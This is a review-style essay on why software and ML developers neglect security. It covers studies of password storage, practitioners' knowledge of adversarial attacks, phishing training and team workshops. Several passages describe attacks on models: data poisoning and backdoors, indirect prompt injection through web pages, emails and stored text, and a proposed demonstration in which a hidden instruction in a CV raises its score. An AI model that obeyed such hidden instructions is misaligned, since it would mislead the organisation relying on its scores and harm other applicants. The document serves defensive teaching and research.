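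Developers had to switch on Spring's protection themselves, and none of the ten Spring users without the instruction did so successfully. A security feature that must be switched on is of little use to developers who aren't thinking about security. To help them, it would have to be a secure default, a setting that is safe unless the developer deliberately changes it.

The choice of programming language may matter too. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2020) analysed scores from the same contest series that Votipka's team studied. Programs in statically type-safe languages, which catch many kinds of misuse of data before the program runs, were 11 times less likely to have a security flaw than programs in C or C++. Teams chose their own languages, though, so some of the difference may come from differences between the teams.

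The evidence on lack of time is weaker, because none of these researchers varied the deadline. Acar and colleagues noticed that participants who could use any source read some official documentation, but often pasted in code from Stack Overflow as the time limit approached. Naiakshina's freelancers had no fixed deadline and still left security out, so time pressure can't be the whole explanation.

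Freelancers seemed to treat security as extra work, however. When the €100 job offer mentioned secure storage, 11 of 31 accepted it, compared with 12 of 18 when it did not. One freelancer asked for another €20 to add the protection. When the pay was €200, 11 of 22 freelancers hashed the passwords in their first version, compared with 6 of 20 when it was €100. That difference was not statistically significant, and a larger study might settle whether better pay helps.

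### Are developers the enemy?

If developers keep making the same mistakes, one response is to stop relying on them. Wurster and van Oorschot (2008), in *The Developer is the Enemy*, argued that it is unrealistic to turn every programmer into a security expert. They preferred to improve the few widely used libraries that everyone else builds on. Their main example was the buffer overflow, in which input too long for its allotted space spills into neighbouring memory and may let an attacker run code. Researchers had built many tools to help developers find these flaws, but few developers used them. Operating system changes that made overflows harder to exploit did far more good and required no work from most developers.

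Green and Smith (2016), in *Developers are Not the Enemy!*, objected to this hostile attitude. They work in usable security, a field that studies whether people can use the protections experts design. Earlier researchers in the field had argued that users who choose weak passwords are often responding sensibly to badly designed systems. Green and Smith extended the argument to developers, who are usually not security experts either. If a cryptographic library is easy to misuse, its designers should fix it instead of blaming developers.

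The two papers have opposite titles, but both broadly recommend libraries that an ordinary developer can use safely. They differ mainly over whom to blame. The password experiments support Green and Smith on this point, since the same kind of person often wrote secure code when asked to and almost never did otherwise.

But a library can protect only the developers who use it, and only against the dangers its designers foresaw. Half of the contest teams left out a necessary protection. A better encryption library won't help a team that omits an authentication code because it never thought about tampering, unless the library always adds one and nobody switches it off to save time. Votipka and colleagues judged that automated tools for finding flaws would have missed most of the vulnerabilities in their sample, because these were design mistakes. They recommended that companies have a security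 expert choose the tools or review the work.

Das Chowdhury, Hallett and colleagues (2021) reached a similar view in *Developers Are Neither Enemies Nor Users*, a review of 72 papers. They found that simple interfaces help but are not enough. In one experiment they discuss, developers wrongly believed their code was secure in 20% of the tasks where it worked. Das Chowdhury and colleagues argue that the designers of many tools assume developers are experts who treat security as a priority, and that designers would make better tools by working directly with developers and security specialists.

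The usable-security argument is most convincing for routine problems such as password storage, where one method suits nearly everyone and a library can apply it automatically. People still have to decide what an attacker might want from a particular system and which parts need protection, and security knowledge matters more for those decisions because no library automates them.

### What carries over to ML developers

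The finding about instructions probably applies best to ML developers. A company that orders a model usually specifies accuracy, speed and cost. If students and freelancers ignore an unmentioned requirement as familiar as password security, ML developers will probably ignore one that fewer people have heard of, such as checking where a model file came from. Naming the danger in the instructions might therefore help, and it costs less than a training course.

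The results on tools and copied code also seem relevant. Like the people who used Stack Overflow, the inference-server developers who borrowed from other projects quickly got code that worked but contained a vulnerability. ML developers may even be in a worse position than the students, because loading a model file doesn't look like a security decision, while anyone building a registration page can see that it handles passwords.

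The effect of experience is harder to judge. Many ML developers trained in statistics and may have written less production software than the freelancers in the study by Jost and colleagues. If programming experience improves security, they would be at a disadvantage, and courses in ordinary software engineering might help them as much as courses on attacks. None of these experiments tested this, because none included an ML task.

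A developer told to store passwords securely can find a good method online and copy it, but one told to make a language model ignore hidden commands in a CV cannot, because nobody has a complete fix. The developer has to understand the weakness well enough to limit what the model can do. Weaknesses in the model itself probably demand more knowledge than password storage does, and even a well-trained developer will solve them less completely.

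Few researchers have repeated experiments of this kind. Mack, Berens and colleagues (2026), in *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy*, searched 13 conferences and workshops from 2016 to 2025 and found only 24 papers that replicated a user study. None kept both the original method and the original type of participants and setting. The effect of asking for password security is better supported than most findings because it appeared among students, freelancers and company developers, although largely the same researchers ran those studies. A comparable test for ML would give developers a model to deploy, tell half of them to protect it against a malicious file, and count how many in each group load the file safely.

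## What do ML developers know about attacks, and why do they seldom consult specialists?

Researchers have studied what ML developers know about attacks mostly through interviews and surveys rather than experiments. Most of the answers date from before products built on LLMs became common, so they may not reflect what developers know now. People who agree to talk to a security researcher are probably more interested in security than their colleagues, so developers as a whole may have known less than the results suggest.

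### What developers had heard of by 2022

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person in charge of securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems.

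The interviewers then went through a list of attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most. Ten chose poisoned training data and six chose theft of the model. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter until users taught it to post abuse. Nobody chose attacks on the ML supply chain or on software dependencies, which cover malicious model files and flawed libraries. Each organisation could name only one attack, so some may have ranked these second. Still, 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care, so they had more reason than most to know the risks.

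For *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Boenisch, Battis and colleagues surveyed 83 people who work with ML, mostly in Europe, between July and October 2020. They named and briefly explained four attacks on models, and 24% of participants had never heard of any of them. About two-thirds called the security of models important or very important, but participants' ratings of its importance had no measurable relation to how much they knew about attacks and defences.

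Knowledge rose moderately with years of ML work (a correlation of 0.36) and did not depend on degree level. Only 30% had learned about the subject at university, while nearly three-quarters named practice as a source. One participant had never thought about securing models because the models were for research rather than production. The participants were unpaid volunteers for a survey that announced its subject, so they probably knew more than the average ML developer.

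Interviews give a better idea of the gaps in knowledge. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. (The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but says the pandemic forced them online, so 2020 is more likely.) Participants drew their ML system and marked where an attacker might strike.

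Many participants confused attacks on the model with ordinary break-ins. When the interviewers brought up model backdoors, one participant talked about malicious Python modules instead. Another thought that an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the training data, although an ordinary user could upload poisoned data. Malicious modules and cloud break-ins are real dangers, but a developer who confuses them with attacks on the model will conclude that a well-guarded server protects the model too.

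Participants assumed that ordinary attacks happen but were much more sceptical about attacks on models. Seven of the 15 doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability. But one participant, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen plenty of criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit semi-automated fraud, probably without having heard of adversarial machine learning.

Self-reported knowledge was a poor measure of what participants understood. One who claimed no knowledge of security correctly explained that somebody could send the company's model 100,000 images, collect the results and train a copy.

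For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people, of whom 82% said they knew about ML, 34.5% about security and 28.7% about adversarial machine learning. To check for guesswork, the researchers included a made-up attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Participants rated it well below the real attacks, but some still reported high concern.

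Twenty-four survey participants (17.3%) had seen someone circumvent an AI system, but only five replies clearly described attacks on a model. Two of the five concerned self-driving cars that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately. In a clearer case, people hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

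Grosse and colleagues recruited survey participants partly from users of a toolkit for testing models against attacks. Nine people declined to take part after seeing the questionnaire because they knew too little, had never come across the subject or thought it irrelevant to their work. The survey therefore probably missed many of the developers who knew least.

### Why almost nobody defended a model

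Some developers knew about attacks and still did nothing, so low awareness alone doesn't explain why defences were so rare. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) looked for the reasons in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewing 21 data scientists, data engineers and people in similar jobs for about 80 minutes each. The participants had 1 to 14 years of experience, in fields from property valuation to defence. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place.

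Most of the developers had never had a reason to learn about attacks. ML changes so quickly that people learn only what a project, a degree or a compliance course requires, and these almost never covered attacks on models. One data scientist, who forecast sales, had taken company security training that warned against writing passwords on sticky notes. The data scientist had heard about people fooling image detectors only on a podcast, and said the subject would never have come up without such chance encounters. Anyone who wanted to know more had to turn to research papers, which one participant had to read three or four times to understand.

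The exception was a participant who did data science for a defence intelligence agency, where the team expects enemies to tamper with its data. Even there, outside data suppliers needed convincing that such attacks happen.

Developers also struggled to judge whether their own systems were at risk. One engineer's company let clients send data to its models over the internet. The engineer knew about misleading inputs and worried about them a little, but thought an attacker would first have to get deep inside the company's backend.

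This was wrong, because an attacker can create a misleading input without access to the backend. Suppose the model scores CVs and shows applicants their scores. An applicant can change a few words, resubmit the CV, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat until the CV misleads the model. Limiting the number of submissions would slow this down, but a developer who believes the attack is impossible has no reason to set a limit.

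Testing seldom corrected such mistakes. Only one participant had checked a model for weaknesses of this kind before release, and none monitored a running model for attacks. One data scientist asked colleagues to give a new model any input they liked and promised a treat to whoever broke it, which is close to how a security specialist would begin. But when participants tested unusual inputs, they mostly looked for accidental errors, such as negative numbers or an unexpected format.

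Knowing the danger would not have been enough either, because defences compete with other goals, and some make a model less accurate. One analyst said that a bank loses money when accuracy falls, so the security staff would have to adapt rather than the model's developers. Another participant thought customers would accept lower accuracy if the alternative was the collapse of the project. Others mentioned deadlines or the cost of hiring experts. Several free toolkits for testing and defending models already existed, but nobody in the group had heard of any of them.

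These reasons resemble those that the experiments on other developers suggested. Mink and colleagues did not try to measure which reason mattered most, and they deliberately did not count how often each one came up, since 21 interviews can show that a barrier exists but not how common it is. A course on attacks would probably have helped the engineer who misunderstood the backend, but it would have done much less for the analyst, whose objection was about money.

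### Separate teams and nobody in charge

Several participants in the interviews by Mink and colleagues had no contact with anyone they could ask about security. A data science manager in banking described the information security team as "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with it. Some companies held lunchtime talks and other events where staff learned about each other's work, but nobody remembered a security team taking part.

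The same manager was "not that concerned" about attacks on the models because they expected the security team to be the first line of defence, though the team may not have known this. The bank's clients could send questions to the models, so a dishonest client could try to extract private facts about the training data. A team that guards the network would not notice this, because the client would be making ordinary, permitted requests.

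ML work is also split among teams that know little about each other's work. Data engineers gather and clean the data, data scientists train the model, and others run it. One data engineer knew little about what the model would need. One data scientist trained a model on the client's data without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

Those boundaries matter because an attack can cross them. An attacker who plants a backdoor through poisoned data acts at the collection stage, but the harm appears only when the finished model is in use. The people who could have prevented the harm don't see it, and no team has a view of the whole system.

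Like ML teams, app developers often lack access to specialists. Mink and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of app developers had access to a security expert. Expert involvement was associated with more frequent security updates. This gives some support to the idea that collaboration helps, although companies that employ experts may also be better at updating for other reasons.

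Consulting a specialist takes time, and in many companies nobody was responsible for deciding that it was worth doing. When the interviewers asked who was responsible for securing models, different participants named the security programmer, web developers, the IT department and the owner of the company, and one said nobody was. Boenisch and colleagues likewise found companies of every size where nobody was responsible, including large ones that presumably had security staff. Four of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed regarded attacks on models as a problem for someone else, such as a client or another team.

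Companies also passed responsibility to their suppliers. One organisation told Siva Kumar and colleagues that it rented ML as a service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. A participant in the survey by Boenisch and colleagues hoped that the default security of Google's and Amazon's cloud services was enough. Developers therefore relied on security specialists or cloud providers, who often did not know what the model did. Each assumption is reasonable on its own, but together they can leave a model unprotected.

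Some developers did act on their own initiative. One removed private information from a dataset without being asked. Others said they just followed company rules. The password experiments had similar results. Assigning responsibility is cheaper than a course and could come first, because it gives people a reason to learn and to consult a specialist. Mink and colleagues recommend both this and supporting security champions, though they warn that a champion may lack the expertise to build a defence.

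These findings may not fully apply to a typical ML team. Mink and colleagues recruited participants through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and paid each person $89. The advertisement did not mention security, so it didn't attract people with a special interest in it, as other studies probably did. But freelancers who offer ML work on Upwork tend to be young and male, and the participants were aged 23 to 37. They may also have looser ties to an employer and not know about a security team that permanent staff talk to every week, in which case the interviews exaggerate the isolation. The reports of unassigned responsibility are better supported, because Boenisch and colleagues found the same thing in a different group.

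### What security specialists don't know about models

Even a developer who asked a specialist might not have got a useful answer. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts expected the algorithms in popular ML libraries, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, to be already secure against attacks on models. The analysts assumed that companies as large as Google and Facebook, which had published these libraries, had tested them thoroughly.

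This is a fair assumption for ordinary software, because the maker of a library can look for flaws before release and every customer then gets the same tested code. A model is different because much of its behaviour comes from the customer's own training data. Google can test the code that trains a model, but it can't test a CV scorer that a customer will train next year, and the weakness may not exist until the customer trains it.

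The security staff in these interviews also had few suitable tools or records, and most could neither detect an attack on a model nor respond to one. On an ordinary computer, they can collect records of which programs have started and search them for anything odd, but ML systems rarely produced records in a form they could use. If an attack on some kind of model became public, they had no tool to scan their own systems for the same weakness and no agreed scale for how serious it was.

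Later evidence about specialists is limited. David C warns that many security professionals mistake prompt injection for SQL injection, the same kind of error, but this is one expert's observation, with no count of how many do so.

The newest study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), by Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, covers both professions but provides limited evidence. The researchers surveyed 12 professionals, most of whom had worked in both security and ML. They recruited some participants at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so the answers may be much older than the paper. Five of the 12 had come across a security problem in an ML project.

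Kakkad and colleagues report that professionals with a security education were more concerned about attacks on models, while an ML education made no significant difference. If so, the people most worried about attacks would be the ones who don't build the models. But the researchers measured concern with a question that, as printed in the paper, is about whether machine learning is essential in today's computing. Someone can agree that it is without ever having thought about attacks. A group of 12 would also have been too small to support a firm conclusion.

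Their second group, which offers limited evidence about future specialists, consisted of 15 students interested in security, ten of whom specialised in information security. Nearly all had taken part in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. Nine had learned about attacks on websites this way, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning. The researchers then gave the students 15 minutes to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it would confuse one product with another, and nobody succeeded. The puzzle may have been too hard to solve in that time, although about half of the students thought it was enough.

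### Did real attackers use simpler routes?

There is a serious case that ML developers were right to ignore attacks on models. Research papers often describe an attacker who knows a model's weights and calculates the most damaging change to each input. Apruzzese and colleagues argued in 2022 that real attackers use simpler methods. An attacker who can get in with a deceptive email doesn't need to make such calculations.

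Surveys and interviews suggest that some practitioners see attacks on models as less pressing than ordinary security threats. One security analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues that the organisation's main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Grosse and colleagues asked participants about the most pressing security challenges before naming any attacks, and participants mentioned ordinary security more often than attacks on models. About half thought they were unlikely to fall victim to an attack on their AI systems in the following year.

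If attacks are rare, leaving a model undefended can make economic sense. Suppose an attack would cost a bank €20 million, and a defence cuts the yearly chance of one from 2% to 1% but lowers accuracy enough to cost the bank €1 million a year. On average the defence prevents 0.01 × €20 million = €200,000 of damage a year, so the bank is better off without it.

But a bank can only do this calculation if it has some idea how likely an attack is. The developers whom Mink and colleagues interviewed didn't monitor their models for attacks, so they could have suffered some without noticing. Nearly half had never heard of such attacks, so they couldn't have weighed the risk. Few of these companies had deliberately decided to do nothing, though that may have been the right choice for many of them.

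Another weakness of the objection is that some attacks on models are simple. Mink and colleagues list several early attacks outside the laboratory. Attackers fed misleading samples to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malware, so that it labelled harmless files as malicious. Others got past the facial recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, and impersonated its customers. The Twitter users who corrupted Tay only had to talk to it. Attacking a model can itself be the simple route, as it was for the fraudsters in the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues.

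Many of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 fit the objection. Attackers didn't need to fool a model to get into DeepSeek's open database, or to attack the people who downloaded the fake Qwen2 and OpenAI models. These cases are a good reason for an ML developer with one free day to spend it on passwords, permissions and model files before worrying about altered pixels. They don't justify ignoring security altogether, because these simpler attacks involved the developers' own work. When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations to name the most damaging attack, none picked this simpler kind.

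The best reason to dismiss attacks on models was that criminals prefer whatever is easy. LLMs weaken that objection considerably and give those who held it a reason to take prompt injection seriously, because it needs no mathematics and no access to the weights. The studies up to 2023 dealt with poisoning, misleading inputs and stolen models rather than prompt injection.

*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) reports that, according to Microsoft's Security Response Center, indirect prompt injection is one of the most prevalent techniques in real incidents. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the instruction in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list for LLM applications. Neither the list nor Microsoft's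 statement includes a count of incidents, and a ranking reflects experts' judgement as well as experience. They are still much stronger grounds for concern than the handful of cases that participants described to Grosse and colleagues.

The possible damage has grown too, because many developers now build agents, models that can use other software to send email, change files or run commands. Some systems also save what the model writes and let it search those texts later. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* describes an experiment in which researchers achieved a high success rate with a small amount of poisoned text, because the system stored the results and read them again.

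The argument that attackers have simpler routes therefore still holds for attacks that require careful calculation and for models that only the company's own staff can reach, but not for a model that reads text from strangers and can act on it. A developer who builds an agent in 2026 can't reasonably put off learning about attacks on models, as a developer could have in 2020.

Prompt injection also gives developers a better reason to talk to specialists. Microsoft's Security Response Center recommends keeping untrusted text separate, blocking outgoing data with fixed rules that the model cannot override, and using several layers of defence. Security specialists have long experience with all of these measures in ordinary software. They can set them up without knowing how to train a model, as long as a developer tells them what the model reads and which actions it can take.

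## Does security training work?

Companies use "security training" to mean at least three things. General awareness training teaches all staff about topics such as passwords and deceptive emails. It might stop an ML developer from typing a password into a fake login page, and it might have made someone hesitate before running the script in the fake OpenAI repository, since that attack worked much like a deceptive email. Secure-programming training teaches people who write code to check inputs, protect keys and restrict what each program can reach, so it could prevent open databases, leaked secrets and servers that unpickle messages from strangers. ML-specific training covers attacks on models, such as poisoned data and prompt injection, and the danger of loading other people's model files. The engineer who thought that misleading inputs required a break-in needed this third kind.

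Researchers have tested awareness training on tens of thousands of people, programming workshops on a few teams, and ML-specific training hardly at all. Awareness training is also the kind ML developers are most likely to have had, since ML courses seldom cover security.

### Phishing training at a hospital

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to make people click a malicious link or give away a password. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomised trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, an American medical centre.

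The trial covered 19,789 employees, who received one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. The medical centre randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. In four groups, people who clicked saw either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, and the training was either general or about the email that had just fooled them. People in the control group saw an ordinary error message.

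Training helped a little. The trained groups' click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, and after adjusting for other factors, a trained person's odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%). The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

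More than half of the visits to a training page ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions. People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who received one and didn't finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who completed a page of tips did no better than those who abandoned it. But completing a page of tips took one click at the bottom, while completing an exercise meant answering every question, so finishing an exercise may have been a much better sign that someone was careful.

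Employees also had to take an online security course every year. Those who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because it had no group without the course, so a permanent benefit would look the same as no benefit. A permanent benefit seems unlikely, though, because in earlier research people's scores on security quizzes rose after training and fell back within four to five months.

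Training may even backfire. In an earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Among employees offered a voluntary training page after each click, 801 clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the group without training. The researchers did not test mandatory training, which might produce a different result.

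These trials are a good reason to distrust figures from companies that sell training. A vendor can honestly report a large improvement even if nobody learned anything. If a client sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June, its click rate would fall by 94% without any learning. People who volunteer for a course are also probably more careful already, and they are more attentive during it. Participants in one laboratory study spent 15 minutes on the training. Comparisons between organisations have the same problem. Ho and colleagues cite research on 7,089 Korean organisations in which more time spent on training went with fewer security incidents, but an organisation that pays for a lot of training probably pays for better defences too. A vendor's figure can't show that training works without a comparison to similar people who had none.

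### Why developers are a different case

The San Diego result doesn't show that training developers is useless. Hospital staff judge an email in seconds, in the middle of other work, and the attacker can change the bait every time. A developer choosing a file format can spend an afternoon on it, look up the safe option and ask a colleague to check. If a team switches to a format that holds only data, the switch also protects everyone who loads the model later, including people who never took the course.

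The trainees also differ in what they already know. Most office workers have heard of phishing, so a training page can do little more than remind them of it. In a later and smaller experiment by Lain and colleagues, people who got training did no better than people who only got an email warning them of consequences if they clicked again. ML developers may have much more to learn, since nearly half of those Mink and colleagues interviewed did not know about attacks on models.

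Some of the result probably applies to ML developers. Ho and colleagues suspect that employees ignored the training because security was secondary to what they were trying to do. The students and freelancers in the password experiments behaved in much the same way. An online course that ML developers click through between experiments would probably do little good.

ML developers use email like other employees, so they face the same phishing risk. If more than half of an organisation's staff will click on a phishing link within eight months, a company that trains valuable models has to assume that an attacker will eventually get someone's login. It would do better to limit what each login can access than to try to train staff never to click.

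### Workshops for working programmers

The evidence on programming courses so far was discouraging but weak, and neither the secure-programming contest nor the Bonn password experiment followed people back to their jobs. *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?*, by Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, describes how researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology in Germany followed a team at a multinational software company back to its work.

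The team had 37 members on three continents, with plenty of programming experience and little knowledge of security. The company hired consultants, who spent two months attacking the team's product in a penetration test and reported 56 vulnerabilities, 24 of them critical. A month after handing over the results, a consultant ran a three-day workshop for 23 members of the team, with talks, hacking exercises and a group challenge. The researchers followed the team for a year.

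At first the results looked good. The team had fixed only 4% of the vulnerabilities before the workshop, but fixed about 77% in the two months after it. The report alone had evidently drawn little attention, since eight of the 12 people who answered a questionnaire just before the workshop had not looked at its findings. The workshop may have prompted the team to act, but Türpe and colleagues could not rule out that the fixes simply followed the product's release schedule.

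Six to ten months after the workshop, the researchers interviewed 14 developers and managers. Many said they were more aware of security, but they could not point to any specific change in how they worked. One of the team's seven subgroups had added a few general reminders to a checklist, such as to consider whether a new feature might introduce vulnerabilities. Nobody could name anyone responsible for the product's security.

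The developers had practical reasons for carrying on as before. Customers didn't ask for security, so it wasn't on the feature list, and managers gave the developers no extra time for it. One developer said of security work that "if we did not do it, nobody would notice". Managers did watch the number of open vulnerabilities, which helps explain why the team fixed them. But managers regarded all other security work as the developers' own job and thought training was enough to prepare them for it. The workshop also had a weakness, because the consultant was very good at showing attacks but seldom joined discussions about how to fix the flaws.

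*Can security become a routine?* (Poller, Kocksch and colleagues, 2017) describes the same pattern after a similar test and training. The developers understood security better and fixed the reported vulnerabilities while stabilising the product, but they kept building new features as before. They admitted that something needed to change but defended the way of working that prevented it. The two papers share three authors and may be about the same team, so they shouldn't count as two independent findings.

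Weir, Becker and colleagues report a more hopeful result in *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*. They interviewed 15 experts about what had worked in their efforts to make development teams more secure, and concluded that motivating developers was one of the main ways to get improvements. They used the answers to design workshops for teams with no security expert, totalling six hours over three months. They ran the workshops in three organisations and interviewed participants beforehand, straight afterwards and a year later. By their account, the teams improved and the improvement lasted.

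There are several reasons for caution. Weir and colleagues had no control group, because running a second team in parallel wasn't practical. They estimated what would have happened without the workshops from each team's starting point and its leaders' existing plans. They relied on interviews, yet they describe the result as proof that the workshops can improve the security of code. People who enjoyed a course may sincerely overestimate how much they changed. Weir ran the workshops and, according to Lancaster University's *CyberASAP* project page, led an effort to turn them into a business, though that project published the full instructions for anyone to use.

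Training can probably get a team to repair flaws that somebody has already found. It is much less clear that it changes how the team writes new code, and the multinational team's experience suggests that changing that also takes time, a person in charge and a manager who notices. Spreading the workshops over three months may have helped Weir's teams, but nobody has compared the two formats directly. Timely reminders may be a cheaper supplement. Weir and colleagues cite an experiment with 47 developers in which the researchers blamed vulnerabilities mainly on developers' focus on normal cases and the low priority of security. They recommended reminding developers when they need it rather than giving them more training.

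### Official requirements for ML-specific training

As of late 2026, no well-known trial has counted the vulnerabilities in ML systems after their developers took a course on attacks and defences. The closest study gave students a chatbot puzzle (Kakkad and colleagues), but it did not test whether they later built safer systems. The argument for ML-specific training is that developers can't guard against attacks they have never heard of. This is a good argument, but it also applied to phishing training, which has had limited success.

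Governments recommend such training anyway. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) calls on organisations to include AI in their security training, keep the content up to date and tailor it to each person's role. Under the code, all staff must keep up with the latest threats to AI systems, and developers must be trained in secure coding and system design specific to AI.

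Sotiropoulos's government-commissioned *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* suggests fitting training to the system and to each person's role. A team that builds a fraud detector would learn about poisoned data, misleading inputs, model theft and attacks through suppliers. A team that builds a chatbot on somebody else's LLM would study OWASP's list of risks for LLM applications and learn to check inputs for prompt injection. (A course that stopped there would leave the team overconfident, because they also have to learn to restrict what the model can do.) Heads of security would learn about governance and incident response, and operations staff about protecting the running system. For small firms, Sotiropoulos accepts written coding standards, code reviews and mentoring in place of formal courses. These may well be better than a course, because they deal with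 code that the developer is writing.

The UK code is voluntary, so "shall" marks a requirement only for organisations that choose to follow it, and "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI based a standard on the code and repeated the training provisions almost word for word. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported in January that the government would soon update the code to match the standard.

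The European standard is not law either. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a company following certain standards meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a standard gets this status only after the EU's Official Journal refers to it, and that the first were due in 2026 from two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for the ETSI standard, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), links it to no directive or regulation, so following it seems to bring no legal advantage under the Act so far. A customer can still make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, and the AI Standards Hub lists supplier requirements and procurement among the standard's uses.

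Neither document's training provisions set a minimum number of hours or require companies to check whether developers write safer code afterwards, so a company could arguably comply by using a web page that most people close within 10 seconds.

### A half-day session on the team's own code

A company that wants more than compliance could design a session that avoids the weaknesses of the workshops above. For the team that built the CV scorer, a security specialist would go through the code a few days beforehand and count four things: places where a program loads a model or a message with pickle, working keys in code and notebooks, permissions that the scoring service has but doesn't need, and how many of 20 hostile CVs get a better score than they deserve. If the company has several ML teams, it would draw lots to decide which go first. The others would wait three months and serve as the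 control group.

The session starts with about 45 minutes of demonstration. On an isolated machine with fake keys, the specialist loads a model file that works normally but also prints the keys on the screen. The specialist next shows a CV with a hidden instruction that raises its score, then opens the team's own code at the line that would have loaded the malicious file, so that everyone sees the attack could happen to them.

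For the next hour and a half, the developers work in pairs to fix what the specialist found. One pair replaces pickle with a format that holds only data. Another cancels a leaked key, issues a new one and checks what stops working. A third lists everything the model can read and do, and removes whatever the model doesn't need to score a CV. Where possible, each pair also writes an automated test that fails if someone reintroduces the flaw. The specialist stays to help, which the multinational team's consultant rarely did at this stage. Weir and colleagues cite a little evidence for this arrangement, from a study in which a short code review with an expert taught students more than an automated tool did.

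The team's product manager joins for the last 45 minutes. The team gives every unfinished repair an owner and a date, and agrees on one change to its routine, such as having a second person check where an outside model came from before anyone loads it. The manager needs to be there to agree to the time this takes. Otherwise, the developers would be in the same position as the multinational team, more aware of security but without time to work on it.

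Three months later, a specialist who doesn't know which teams attended repeats the four counts and separates old code from new. Most teams would fix old flaws if given a list, so fewer old flaws might only show that the list was useful. If the trained teams' new code contains fewer flaws than the control group's, the session has probably changed their habits. Quiz results and satisfaction scores are easier to collect but not much use here, because a team can enjoy a workshop, as the multinational team did, without changing its habits.

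One company may have too few cases to tell whether training works. Suppose untrained developers choose an unsafe method 20% of the time when they load an outside model, and a training session cuts this to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large an effect, the company would need to observe about 200 of these choices in each group, trained and untrained, and more if teammates copy one another. Few companies' developers make that many choices in three months, so several companies would have to run the same session and pool their counts.

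## How can security knowledge be shared across ML teams?

A security course lasts a day or two, but ML developers load outside models, copy code and set permissions all year. Whether they get good advice when they need it depends partly on how the company organizes security. It can keep specialists in a central team that approves work, place them in ML teams, or train some developers as security champions, who work on security part-time and connect their team with the specialists.

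### Central teams, embedded specialists and champions

Suppose a company has 200 ML developers in 25 teams of eight. According to AppSec Santa, a website about security tools, developers outnumber most security teams by at least 50 to 1, so this company might have four security specialists.

If security specialists form a central team, they see every project, don't share the developers' deadline, and decide what may go live. But developers mostly learn only the rules and whether their project passed, often too late. In the mnemonic security podcast's *ML Engineers these days*, Kyle Gallatin, an ML engineer who has worked at Pfizer and Etsy, described calling in security just before a launch. The specialists listed rules that the team hadn't followed, and the product slipped by two weeks. Gallatin admitted that the developers hadn't told the specialists about the product earlier. A delay like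 that also gives the next team a reason to put off contacting security.

A central team would struggle with the volume of ML experiments too. Gallatin guessed that someone in the same job might try five new libraries and five new models in a week. If all 200 developers did so, the four specialists would have 2,000 items to check each week, with less than five minutes for each. Many would be duplicates, but much of this work happens in notebooks that never enter the repositories where automated checks run, so the specialists may see only the finished product.

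They may also find flaws that nobody fixes. Palombo, Ziaie Tabari and colleagues (2019) report in *Ethnographic Study of Secure Software Development Processes in a Real Company* that developers at one company argued that attackers were unlikely to discover bugs that had been there for years, and that fixing everything would cost too much. Musser and colleagues also warn against "outsourcing" security to a separate team because some early choices, such as how a team prepares its training images, are hard to reverse once the model is trained.

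A security specialist embedded in an ML team can influence design choices by making them with the developers, and they learn from each other as they work. The specialist sees what data the model needs, and the developers get answers while the design can still change. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022), which draws on practitioners' webinars, reports mixed teams as a remedy when developers won't take responsibility for security or nobody knows who is responsible.

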